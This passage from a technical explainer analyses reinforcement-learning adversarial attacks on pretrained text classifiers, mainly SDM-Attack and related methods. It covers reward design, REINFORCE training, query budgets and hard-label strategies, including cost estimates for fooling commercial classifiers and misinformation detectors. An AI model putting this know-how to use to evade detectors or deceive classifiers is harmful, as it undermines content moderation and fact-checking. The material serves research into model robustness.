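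The disadvantage is that the agent can't return to a word, even if a later substitution makes that word important. It also can't try the most promising word first, which matters in classification because an attack stops as soon as the label changes. In translation, quality falls gradually, and Zou and colleagues measure it at the end of the pass, so their agent has less to gain from choosing its own order.

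Zou and colleagues' trained agent did about as well as a search guided by the victim's gradients, which also needs a reference translation for every sentence. On Chinese-to-English translation with a word-level Transformer, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 41.16 to 33.72 with the agent and to 33.46 with the gradient search. Human raters scored the agent's altered sentences higher for preserving meaning, at 3.73 out of 5 against 3.23. With a Transformer that splits words into pieces, the BLEU scores were almost equal and the gradient search scored slightly higher on meaning, at 3.88 against 3.79. Zou and colleagues did not compare left-to-right order with free choice, and the two attacks differ in too many other ways for these results to show which is better.

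### Was SDM-Attack the first of its kind?

Fang and colleagues describe their work as the first to model attacks on pre-trained language models as sequential decision-making. The word "pre-trained" matters because others had already used the same formulation to attack other models. Zou and colleagues attacked translation models that had learned only from translated sentence pairs. *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) defined states, actions and an environment for attacks on convolutional and recurrent text classifiers, and used a mask to stop the agent from changing the same word twice. Unlike in Fang and colleagues' attack, the state was a list of important words from a whole collection of texts, and one action could change a word in many texts at once. An episode ended when enough of the texts had fooled the classifier or no words were left.

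The 2020 attack by Zang and colleagues is a more serious challenge to the claim. It targeted three pre-trained models, ALBERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, nearly three years before SDM-Attack. Each action is a choice of a word and a substitute, and the attack aims to learn a policy for a series of such actions. Zang and colleagues refer to a Markov decision process when describing how the policy is learned. The value of an earlier substitution also includes later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.4.

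The attack's policy chooses every substitution in a round before the text changes, so replacing one word does not affect which word comes next in that round. For each original text, the attack keeps one list of probabilities for choosing words and another for each word's substitutes. With a 20-word text and a limit of 25% on changes, it draws five words and their substitutes, then inserts the substitutes one at a time, querying the victim model after each. If none of the five resulting texts changes the label, the attack adjusts its probabilities and draws again for the original text. It can discover this way that two words work well together, but only by trying them on that text. In the version for hard-label attacks, a BERT-based network that reads only the original text supplies the initial probabilities for choosing words.

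Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make an attack sequential by itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, go further in this direction and train a network to propose all the substitutes from the original text, independently of one another:

$$A_\theta(x' \mid x) = \prod_{j \in S(x)} A_\theta(t'_j \mid x)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of positions to change and $t'_j$ is the new token at position $j$. The positions are random during training and come from a static ranking by deletion during an attack. The network receives one reward for the whole altered text, so each training episode amounts to a single decision. The attack still reduced accuracy on entailment tasks to about 2% within 20 queries. However, it may insert any token, so this figure is not comparable with results for attacks limited to near-synonyms. In one example, it changed the label by replacing a full stop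 with the letter "g".

MAYA, another earlier attack, appeared in September 2021 and is closer to SDM-Attack. *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) trains an agent to choose each edit based on the current sentence, and tests it against BERT and RoBERTa. Each edit rewrites a phrase or replaces a word. If the edit doesn't change the classifier's label, the agent chooses the next one based on the edited sentence. This makes MAYA a sequential attack on pre-trained models in the ordinary sense of the words.

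The main difference is that MAYA's agent learns to imitate a search algorithm. When no edit succeeds immediately, that algorithm picks the one that lowers the victim model's confidence most. The paper calls the method reinforcement learning, but the agent is trained to predict the algorithm's choice, without any reward from later steps. It learns to make a good next edit without querying the victim model about every option, but nothing in its training favors a weak first edit that would make the second one more effective.

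A month before SDM-Attack, *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) also described an attack as a sequential decision process, in this case against models that rank documents for search queries. Fang and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad, because the general idea was already in use. Their more specific contribution was to attack pre-trained classifiers with a word finder that was trained on the return of the whole attack path and read the altered text before every choice. None of these earlier attacks combined all of those features.

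## Why are rewards scarce along the way, and what stands in for them?

An attack succeeds when the classifier's label changes, which happens at the last step of an attack path or not at all. If the agent were rewarded only for changing the label, nearly all of its episodes before training would end with the same return, and an attempt that almost changed the label would earn no more than one that came nowhere close.

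Suppose that a text has 20 replaceable words with 50 candidates each. The label changes only if the attack replaces two particular words, and only 3 of the 50 candidates work for each. An agent that picks words and candidates at random succeeds in two steps with probability

$$\left(\frac{2}{20} \cdot \frac{3}{50}\right)\left(\frac{1}{19} \cdot \frac{3}{50}\right) \approx \frac{1}{53{,}000}$$

If a rule always supplies a working candidate, only the choice of words is left to chance, and the probability of success rises to 2/20 × 1/19, or 1 in 190. Changing five random words out of the 20 instead of two raises the chance of including both necessary words to 1 in 19, provided that the three unnecessary changes do no harm.

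Luck matters because, as Wiewiora (2003) points out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, an agent has to reach its goal at least once before it can find the best way there. If it initially underestimates the value of each action, the time to a first success can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Fang and colleagues use random and short-sighted strategies at the start of training, partly to give the agent better examples to learn from.

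SDM-Attack's substitution rule brings the odds closer to 1 in 190 than to 1 in 53,000. But for the rule to work, good candidates have to be identified before the label changes. In the example, none of the 50 candidates for the first word changes the label, so the label can't be used to identify the three that work. SDM-Attack uses the victim model's probabilities instead.

### The reward in SDM-Attack

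SDM-Attack's reward at each step has three parts. The main part concerns the attack itself. Let $x_t$ be the text after step $t$ and $y$ the true label:

$$r_t^{\text{att}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label changes} \\ -1 & \text{if the episode ends without a change} \\ P(y \mid x_{t-1}) - P(y \mid x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At each step before the episode ends, the agent's reward is the drop in the true label's probability since the previous step. If a substitution raises this probability, the reward is negative.

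The other two parts are penalties for damage to the text:

$$r_t^{\text{flu}} = \frac{1}{|x_t|} \sum_i \big(\text{LM}(w_i \mid x_t) - \text{LM}(w_i \mid x_{t-1})\big)$$

$$r_t^{\text{sim}} = \text{Sim}(x_0, x_{t-1}) - \text{Sim}(x_0, x_t)$$

$\text{LM}$ is the loss of GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. The loss is high where a word is hard to predict, so the fluency penalty measures, on average, how much harder each word becomes to predict. The similarity penalty is the fall in similarity to the original text $x_0$. Either penalty can be negative, which makes it a bonus, for instance when a common word replaces a rare one.

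The total reward is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{att}} - r_t^{\text{flu}} - 0.2\, r_t^{\text{sim}}$$

Fang and colleagues chose the weights 1, 1 and 0.2 to keep the rewards and penalties in a similar range. If a substitution lowers the true label's probability from 0.90 to 0.70, raises GPT-2's average loss by 0.05 and lowers the similarity by 0.10, the agent receives a reward of 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13.

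The attack also uses the reward to choose each substitute, but the paper is ambiguous about which reward. It says that the candidate with the highest instant reward is chosen, but refers to the formula for $r_t^{\text{att}}$ instead of the one for the total. The difference matters most at the last step, because every candidate that changes the label has an $r_t^{\text{att}}$ of 1, and only the penalties could separate a natural-sounding substitute from an awkward one.

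The label gives no signal during the attack because it stays the same until the attack succeeds. The victim's probabilities do provide an intermediate signal, and Fang and colleagues use them in the reward at every step, although they describe the attack as a process "without any direct intermediate signals". But the probabilities don't show what will happen later, so a large drop at one step doesn't guarantee an early change of label.

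### When extra rewards change the task

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps to a task whose real reward comes only at the end. It speeds up learning if the extra rewards lead the agent towards the goal, but Wiewiora warns that arbitrary ones can make the agent learn a policy that collects them while doing the original task badly.

An agent that is rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away can collect more reward by going back and forth than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this well-known problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. SDM-Attack can't loop like this because it never changes the same word twice, but its rewards could still favour a worse path over a better one.

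Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It starts with a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the task's own discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back costs as much, after discounting. Over a whole attack path of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

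$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(x_t) - \Phi(x_{t-1})\big) = \gamma^{T+1} \Phi(x_T) - \gamma \Phi(x_0)$$

The term with $\Phi(x_0)$ is the same for every path that starts from the same text, so it can't change which path is best. The term with $\Phi(x_T)$ depends on where the path ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) therefore requires the final state to have a potential of zero in tasks that end. In its example, an agent can finish in a state with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no real reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the state with no real reward at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.10.

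Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that other forms can be harmless in particular tasks, but come with no guarantee that covers every task. Showing that such a reward is harmful therefore requires an example, not just proof that it fails the condition.

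### A longer path with a higher return

The drop in probability looks much like a difference in potential. If the potential is minus the true label's probability, $\Phi(x) = -P(y \mid x)$, the condition calls for an extra reward of

$$P(y \mid x_{t-1}) - \gamma P(y \mid x_t)$$

Unlike potential-based shaping, SDM-Attack's reward omits the discount factor $\gamma$. Its reward at the last step is also just 1 or −1, with no term for the drop in probability. Potential-based shaping would add $P(y \mid x_{T-1})$ at that step, since the final potential is zero.

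Text 2 in the earlier three-word example shows that this can matter. Changing A, C and B in that order took the true label's probability from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.55 and then 0.40, which changed the label. Changing only B and C took it from 0.90 to 0.75 and then 0.45, which was also enough. As an illustration, assume that there are no penalties and that $\gamma = 0.9$. SDM-Attack's returns for the two paths are

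$$G_{ACB} = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.81 \times 0.15 + 0.729 \times 1 = 1.03$$

$$G_{BC} = 0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.945$$

The longer path has the higher return. The ranking is the same under Fang and colleagues' pseudocode, which starts discounting one step later than their formula and gives returns of 1.145 for the longer path and 1.05 for the shorter one.

The next table compares these returns with those from other rewards for the same two paths.

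| Reward | A, C, B | B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the change of label, nothing before it | 0.729 | 0.810 |
| SDM-Attack's reward without penalties | 1.031 | 0.945 |
| The same, but the last step also earns its drop in probability | 1.140 | 1.188 |
| 1 for the change of label plus the potential-based reward | 1.539 | 1.620 |

The potential-based reward adds 0.81 to both returns, so the shorter path keeps its lead of 0.081. SDM-Attack's reward reverses the order, which no potential-based reward could do. The third row shows that this reversal comes mostly from the last step, where the B, C path makes its largest drop, from 0.75 to 0.45, and SDM-Attack gives no reward for it. Rewarding this drop puts the shorter path ahead again, even with $\gamma$ still missing.

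The same effect appears whenever an unnecessary substitution lowers the probability enough. Take a path that changes the label at step $T$, and insert a substitution just before the last one that lowers the true label's probability by $d$. This adds $\gamma^T d$ to the return and delays the reward of 1 by a step, which costs $\gamma^T(1 - \gamma)$. The return goes up if

$$d > 1 - \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an unnecessary substitution therefore increases the return if it lowers the probability by more than 0.10. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the problem worse. Without discounting, any drop is enough, and the return of a successful path is $1 + P(y \mid x_0) - P(y \mid x_{T-1})$, which is highest when the attack lowers the probability as far as possible before changing the label.

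The penalties, by contrast, favor the shorter path, because another substitution usually makes the text less fluent and less similar to the original. If every substitution in the example incurs the same penalty, the shorter path has the higher return once that penalty exceeds about 0.117. A 0.10 fall in similarity and a 0.10 rise in GPT-2's average loss would give a penalty of 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, just above that threshold.

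Whether a substitution is really penalized this much depends on the length of the text, because the fluency penalty is an average over all the words. In a 20-word text, the average rises by 0.10 when GPT-2 assigns the whole text a probability about 7 times lower ($e^2$), which one rare synonym can easily cause. In a 200-word text, the same rise requires a probability about 485 million times lower ($e^{20}$). One odd word rarely has that effect, so the penalties give less protection against unnecessary changes in long reviews.

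Discounting causes another distortion in long texts. A change of label at the twentieth step adds only 0.12 to the return, less than a drop of 0.15 in probability at the first step. Similarly, the −1 for failure lowers the return by only 0.015 at the fortieth step. The agent's return then depends mostly on how far the first few substitutions lower the probability, which is close to what a greedy attack maximizes.

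These calculations show what the reward favours, but a trained policy may not exploit it. The substitution rule normally takes a candidate that changes the label as soon as one is available, so the agent can lengthen a path only by choosing words that have no such candidate. In Fang and colleagues' tests on long IMDB reviews, SDM-Attack changed a smaller share of the words than TextFooler, BERT-Attack or A2T, so there is no sign that it pads its attacks heavily. But the reward does little to steer the agent towards the short B, C path in texts like Text 2, where a learned order should improve most on a greedy one.

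Fluency and similarity are part of what the attacker wants, so the penalties are meant to change which path is best. They are therefore not reward shaping in the same sense. Without discounting, the similarity penalties along a path add up to 0.2 times the total fall in similarity. The Davis review ended at a similarity of 0.57, so its similarity penalties total 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09, compared with a reward of 1 for changing the label.

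### Total drop or latest drop?

Zang and colleagues reward each substitution with the total drop since the original text:

$$r_t = P(y \mid x_0) - P(y \mid x_t)$$

The soft-label attack computes these rewards only after a round in which no altered text changed the label. It learns a new policy for each original text and stops once the label changes, so no training remains to be done and the change of label never earns a reward. The drop in probability replaces the real reward instead of adding to it, so Ng and colleagues' condition doesn't apply.

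XARELLO, an attack on classifiers that detect misinformation, pays only for the latest change. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, give it this reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label changes} \\ -1 & \text{if the agent picks padding or a special marker instead of a word} \\ P(\hat{y} \mid x_{t-1}) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the victim model's label for the original text. This reward is close to SDM-Attack's without the penalties for lost fluency and similarity. XARELLO also has no special penalty for running out of steps.

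The table shows what each attack would pay on an invented path whose second substitution has no effect on the victim model.

| Step | True label's probability afterwards | SDM-Attack, before penalties | Zang and colleagues | XARELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 4 | label changes | 1 | none, the attack ends | 1 |

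Rewarding the total drop favours early progress, because it counts each drop again at every later step. Suppose two substitutions lower the probability by 0.20 and 0.05, whichever comes first. Without discounting, the total-drop rewards sum to 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 if the stronger substitution comes first and 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 if it comes second. Rewarding only the latest drop gives 0.25 in either order. Favouring early progress suits an attack that tests the text after every substitution and stops at the first success.

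The disadvantage is that a useless substitution gets credit for earlier ones. Suppose a round ends after step 3 of the path in the table, with the label unchanged. If later rewards are multiplied by 0.4 per step, as in Zang and colleagues' method, the useless second substitution receives 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.34. The first one, which achieved the largest drop, receives 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.336. If the reward were only the latest drop, the second would receive 0.06 and the first 0.224. Repeated rounds correct some of this error, because the useless substitution earns nothing when it comes first, but each extra round requires more queries.

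XARELLO avoids this problem but has the same bias towards longer paths as SDM-Attack. With the same discount factor, the two paths through Text 2 would have the same returns as before, and XARELLO has no fluency or similarity penalty to counteract the bias. A limit of five steps per training episode keeps the paths short.

Rewards for intermediate steps don't always make up for missing successes. When the victim model was a fine-tuned BERT that checked short factual claims, training raised the share of texts on which XARELLO could fool it from 86.2% to 99.5%. On long news articles, the share rose only from 56.0% to 58.3%. Przybyła and colleagues explain that, under the same limit of five substitutions, the agent could rarely change the label of a long article, so it seldom earned the final reward in training. The rewards it received for every change in probability were not enough to teach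 it a good attack. The number of options may also have contributed, since an article that fills BERT's 512-token window offers 10,240 possible substitutions at each step.

### What is left in the hard-label setting?

All three rewards need the victim's probabilities. A hard-label attacker sees only the predicted label, so it can't measure a drop in probability. The substitution rule that improved the odds to 1 in 190 also fails, because the attacker can't compare two candidates that both leave the label unchanged. At the price and speed that Zang and colleagues give for a commercial classifier, a random search in the 20-word example would need about 106,000 queries for one expected success, which would cost about $211 and take about 29 hours.

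Zang and colleagues suggest a constant reward of −1 for every substitution that fails to change the label. In a failed round of five substitutions, the first gets a credit of −1.65 and the last gets −1, regardless of which words the attack picked. The update encourages new attempts by making the attack less likely to repeat what it has just tried. But the attack can't learn from this reward which of the five substitutions was promising, and they expect the performance of the reward alone to be "very limited".

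They therefore train a policy beforehand on a substitute victim, a model that the attacker controls and whose probabilities are visible. They use BERT for this role. The idea depends on transfer, the tendency of a text that fools one model to fool others as well. The method works as follows:

1. Run the soft-label attack on the substitute, with the total drop in probability as the reward.
2. Train a small network on top of a frozen BERT encoder to give each word of any text a probability of being chosen. The soft-label attack's separate probabilities for each text would be useless for a new one.
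3. For each word in the vocabulary, learn one set of probabilities for its substitutes and use it in every text.
4. Start the attack on the real victim with these probabilities, then continue to draw substitutions and adjust the policy with rewards of −1 until the label changes.

Starting with a trained policy puts the helpful information in the starting point instead of the reward. Q-learning is a method that keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every state. Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based reward in Q-learning has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates, as long as the agent chooses actions by the differences between their estimated values. The proof covers tables of values, so it doesn't extend directly to Zang and colleagues' policy, but the reason for starting with a trained policy is similar.

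The table gives the average number of queries per text in the hard-label tests. The other searches, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, both improve a population of altered texts by trial and error. The genetic algorithm and one version of the learned attack take candidate words from word vectors. The particle swarm and the other version use a dictionary of sememes, small units of meaning that words share.

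| Victim model | Genetic algorithm | Learned attack, same candidates | Particle swarm | Learned attack, same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 299 | 70 | 159 | 51 |
| XLNet | 557 | 55 | 117 | 57 |
| RoBERTa | 163 | 50 | 66 | 28 |
| Commercial service | 29 | 34 | 49 | 33 |

The learned attack used fewer queries in seven of the eight comparisons, and Zang and colleagues report that it also had higher success rates. But its two rivals were originally soft-label searches, which use probabilities to decide which altered texts to keep. Zang and colleagues replaced those probabilities with a signal of success or failure, which removed most of the searches' guidance. The learned attack had also trained on a substitute, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from this training and how much from the rewards of −1.

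### Is reinforcement learning the wrong tool?

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to hard-label attacks on misinformation detectors. The detectors it targets look up evidence for a claim before judging it, and return only "true" or "false". CAMOUFLAGE uses one large language model to rewrite the whole claim and a second to revise the first one's instructions after each failure. It can query the detector at most ten times per claim.

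They argue that several reinforcement-learning methods need examples of successful attacks to learn from, which are what the attacker is trying to produce. They also argue that an agent whose only feedback is success or failure has to find its first successes by chance, and its estimates of how to improve vary so much that training can take hundreds of thousands of iterations. Each iteration needs a query, and commercial services charge for queries and limit their number.

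The need for examples is the weakest of these points, because SDM-Attack, XARELLO and the attack by Zang and colleagues all learn from their own attempts, without starting from a collection of successful attacks.

The point about chance is much stronger, given the odds of 1 in 53,000, but it applies to an agent that starts untrained and learns on the real victim. Zang and colleagues' agent starts with a policy trained on a substitute model, where the attacker can see probabilities and make as many queries as needed. It averages 28 to 70 queries, far fewer than hundreds of thousands but still above CAMOUFLAGE's limit of ten.

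XARELLO shows that a trained agent can stay within ten queries on some tasks. After training, it fooled three fact-checking classifiers on at least 99.5% of texts, using an average of five to seven queries. But it needs the classifier's probabilities, and its training takes many queries. Przybyła and colleagues trained it on 3,200 fact-checking texts for 20 rounds, with five episodes per text in each round and one to five steps per episode, which took between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. At the rates Zang and colleagues give, a commercial service would charge $640 to $3,200 for these queries and take 4 to 19 days to answer them. An attacker with many texts might pay that, but a service that limits queries could make the training impossible.

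Bethany and colleagues' results raise a doubt about substitutes, although they don't test their argument directly, because none of the attacks compared with CAMOUFLAGE uses reinforcement learning. They gave four older attacks, including TextFooler, a RoBERTa model as a substitute for the detectors. Against the three detectors built on large language models, none of these attacks succeeded on more than 4% of the claims, while the best version of CAMOUFLAGE succeeded on 20% to 40%. They concede that the comparison was not entirely fair, since only CAMOUFLAGE could adapt to the real detector's answers. Zang and colleagues' attack can adapt too, but a policy that learned to fool an ordinary classifier may be a poor starting point against a system that also searches for evidence.

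## How does SDM-Attack learn, and how well did it do?

Nobody knows in advance which word of a text is best to replace first, so SDM-Attack's word finder cannot learn from labelled examples. Fang and colleagues instead train it with REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) for networks that make random choices. The word finder tries an attack, and training then makes each of its choices more or less likely, depending on the return that followed.

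### From a return to a change in the network

Training should raise the expected return. If $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that a word finder with parameters $\theta$ follows the attack path $\tau$, and $G(\tau)$ is the return of that path, the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since even a short text has millions of paths. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

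$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$$

This is an average over paths, which can be estimated from a sample. The substitution rule and the change to the text are deterministic, so the probability of a path is the product of the word finder's probabilities at each step, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The victim model affects the estimate only through the return, so REINFORCE works in a black-box attack, where the attacker can't compute the victim's gradients.

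One round of training has three steps:

1. Run an attack on a training text. At each step, draw a word at random according to the word finder's current probabilities.
2. Work backwards from the last step, adding up the discounted rewards: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$.
3. Change the parameters so that the log-probability of each chosen word $i_t$ rises in proportion to $G_t$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(i_t \mid x_t)$$

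The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If $G_t$ is negative, the chosen word becomes less likely. $G_t$ excludes rewards from before step $t$, because the choice at step $t$ cannot have caused them.

The invented four-step path from the comparison of rewards shows the backward sum. Its second substitution had no effect on the victim model, and its fourth changed the label. Without penalties and with $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

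| Step | Reward | Calculation | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.9 × 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.05 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.945 | 1.05 |

### One update with three words

In the invented review "this is a slow and very clumsy sequel", the attack may replace only "slow", "clumsy" and "sequel". The word finder gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose it draws "clumsy", the substitute lowers the true label's probability by 0.30, and the next substitution changes the label. The return from the first step is 0.30 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.20.

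The probabilities come from a softmax over one score per word. For a softmax, the gradient of the chosen word's log-probability is $1 - p$ for that word's own score and $-p$ for each other score, where $p$ is the probability of the word in question. With a learning rate of 0.5, which is far too high for a real network but makes the effect visible, the scores change as follows:

| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
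|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.50 | 0.5 × 1.20 × (−0.5) = −0.30 | 0.37 |
| clumsy | 0.30 | 0.5 × 1.20 × 0.7 = +0.42 | 0.45 |
| sequel | 0.20 | 0.5 × 1.20 × (−0.2) = −0.12 | 0.18 |

"Clumsy" is now the most probable word. SDM-Attack draws words at random only in training. When it attacks, it always takes the most probable word, so this update makes it start with "clumsy" instead of "slow".

In the real system, the update changes the weights of a BERT encoder and a linear layer, which produce the scores for every text. An update on this review therefore also changes which words the attack prefers in other reviews. This lets the word finder handle texts it has never seen, but an unlucky draw on one text can make its choices worse on others.

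### What happens without a baseline

Most versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline from the return before the update, so that a choice becomes more likely only if its return was above the baseline. Williams included this step in the algorithm's name, an acronym in which "OR" stands for "offset reinforcement", the reward minus the baseline. The baseline may be zero, and the algorithm that Fang and colleagues published doesn't subtract one.

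Suppose that in the "sequel" review, the label changes at the second step whichever word is replaced first. Replacing "slow" first lowers the true label's probability by 0.10, giving a return of 1.00. Replacing "clumsy" first lowers it by 0.30, giving a return of 1.20. Replacing "sequel" first is a mistake, since it raises the probability by 0.10, but the later success still brings the return to 0.80.

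If the word finder draws "sequel", the update without a baseline raises that word's probability from 0.20 to 0.29, even though its return is the lowest of the three. The average return under the current probabilities is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 1.02. Subtracting this average as the baseline changes the return for "sequel" from 0.80 to −0.22, so the update lowers the word's probability to 0.18.

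Over many draws, the mistakes cancel out. The average update to a word's score is proportional to

$$p_k \left(G_k - \bar{G}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the word's probability, $G_k$ the return that follows it and $\bar{G}$ the average return. "Clumsy" therefore gains on average and the other two words lose, with or without a baseline. In general, subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the chosen word leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

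$$\sum_i \pi_\theta(i \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(i \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i \pi_\theta(i \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline changes how far single updates scatter around that average. For the score of "clumsy", the updates before multiplying by the learning rate are:

| Word drawn | Probability of the draw | Without a baseline | With a baseline of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
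| slow | 0.5 | −0.300 | +0.006 |
| clumsy | 0.3 | +0.840 | +0.126 |
| sequel | 0.2 | −0.240 | +0.066 |
| Average | | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.515 | 0.052 |

Without the baseline, the score of "clumsy" falls in 70% of the draws, even though it should rise. The update's variance is about 97 times as high, so training would need about 97 times as many draws to estimate its average equally well.

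*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes slow and unstable learning in REINFORCE to this kind of variance. Williams describes a worse outcome when choosing between two actions that both earn positive rewards. With a baseline of zero, the probabilities drift partly at random and may settle permanently on the worse action, because an action whose probability is almost zero is rarely tried again. Any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favour the better action.

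However, a baseline doesn't always reduce variance. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, say that using the average return as the baseline minimizes variance, but *ABC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives a counterexample. Two actions have rewards of 0 and 1, and the policy picks the better one with probability $p$. The variance is $p(1-p)^3$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the average return as the baseline. The baseline increases the variance when $p$ exceeds 2/3. At $p = 0.9$, it raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0576, a factor of 64.

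In that example, the worse action has a reward of zero, so without a baseline it causes no update. In SDM-Attack, a failed attack ends with a reward of −1 and a successful one with a reward of 1. On short texts, failures therefore typically have negative returns and successes positive ones, so the missing baseline should do less harm. It should do more harm when nearly every attack succeeds, because then nearly all returns are positive, as in the "sequel" review.

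Long texts have the same problem even when attacks fail. Discounting makes a late penalty of −1 almost negligible, so a failed attack can still have a positive return at the start. The update then makes the attack's first choice more likely.

Fang and colleagues could have added a baseline without extra queries by using a running average of past rewards, as Williams suggests. However, a running average over all texts doesn't account for some texts being easier to attack than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Mishra and colleagues analyse, instead makes several attempts at the same problem and subtracts their average reward from the reward for each attempt. To use this method, SDM-Attack would have to run several attack paths on each text, which would increase the number of queries per text accordingly. If every path on a text earned the same return, the word finder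 would learn nothing from that text.

### Which substitution deserves the credit?

A return is also a poor guide to which choice in a path produced it. In the four-step path above, the second substitution did nothing, yet its return of 0.945 is 90% of the first one's. The update makes both choices more likely by similar amounts, because most of each return comes from the change of label at the end.

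Williams considered the harder case in which the only reward comes at the end of an episode. He found that REINFORCE learns especially slowly there, and it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier choices. Mishra and colleagues show the same problem in language models that receive one reward for a complete answer. Without discounting, the return is identical at every word, so filler gets as much credit as the decisive step in the reasoning.

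SDM-Attack does somewhat better because it also rewards each drop in the true label's probability. These rewards separate useful choices from useless ones only slightly, because a drop of 0.15 is small compared with a final reward of 1. A baseline that depended on the current text would separate them more clearly. If attacks continuing from the text after the first substitution had an average return of 1.00, the useless second substitution would count as 0.945 − 1.00 = −0.055, and the update would discourage it.

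The discount factor reduces the credit an early choice gets for a later reward. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Choices made much more than ten steps before the label changes therefore get little credit for the change. This is not a problem for a one-sentence review, because the limit on changes allows only a few steps.

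### Training and its cost

Fang and colleagues trained a word finder for each dataset on 2,500 texts, which took between 2 and 16 hours on one GPU. At the start of training, some of the words are chosen either at random or for their immediate reward alone.

REINFORCE is designed for paths chosen by the current policy, so *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* classes it as an on-policy method. If another strategy, such as a random one, chooses the paths, the plain update gives too much weight to words that strategy picks far more often than the word finder would. The standard correction multiplies each update by the word finder's probability of making the choice and divides it by the other strategy's probability. Without this correction, the early updates are biased, although they may still be a useful start.

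By a rough calculation, training on IMDB can take about 1.1 million queries for one pass through 2,500 reviews. The trained attack changed 4.1% of the words, or about nine in a review of average length. With 50 candidates per word, that is 450 queries per review. Filters reduce the total, while the longer paths of an untrained word finder increase it. On a researcher's own copy of BERT, these queries take only computing time. At the prices and speed that Zang and colleagues gave for a commercial classifier, they would cost about $2,250 and take 13 days.

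Because the trained word finder needs no deletion ranking, it saves about 215 queries on an IMDB review of average length. An attacker would need to target more than 5,000 reviews before this saving alone offset a single pass of training. Shorter attack paths would reduce that number, but the main reason to train a word finder is to find better attacks.

### The main experiment

In 2023, Fang and colleagues tested SDM-Attack on 1,000 texts from each of six datasets. Yelp and IMDB contain long reviews, MR contains single-sentence film reviews, AG's News contains short news items, and SNLI and MNLI contain sentence pairs for judging entailment. They attacked a BERT model fine-tuned for each task and compared SDM-Attack with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the gradient-based A2T.

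All four attacks followed the constraints listed earlier, including the 40% limit on changes, except that BERT-Attack was exempt from the part-of-speech rule and so had more candidate words to choose from. Only SDM-Attack had been trained against the victim model beforehand.

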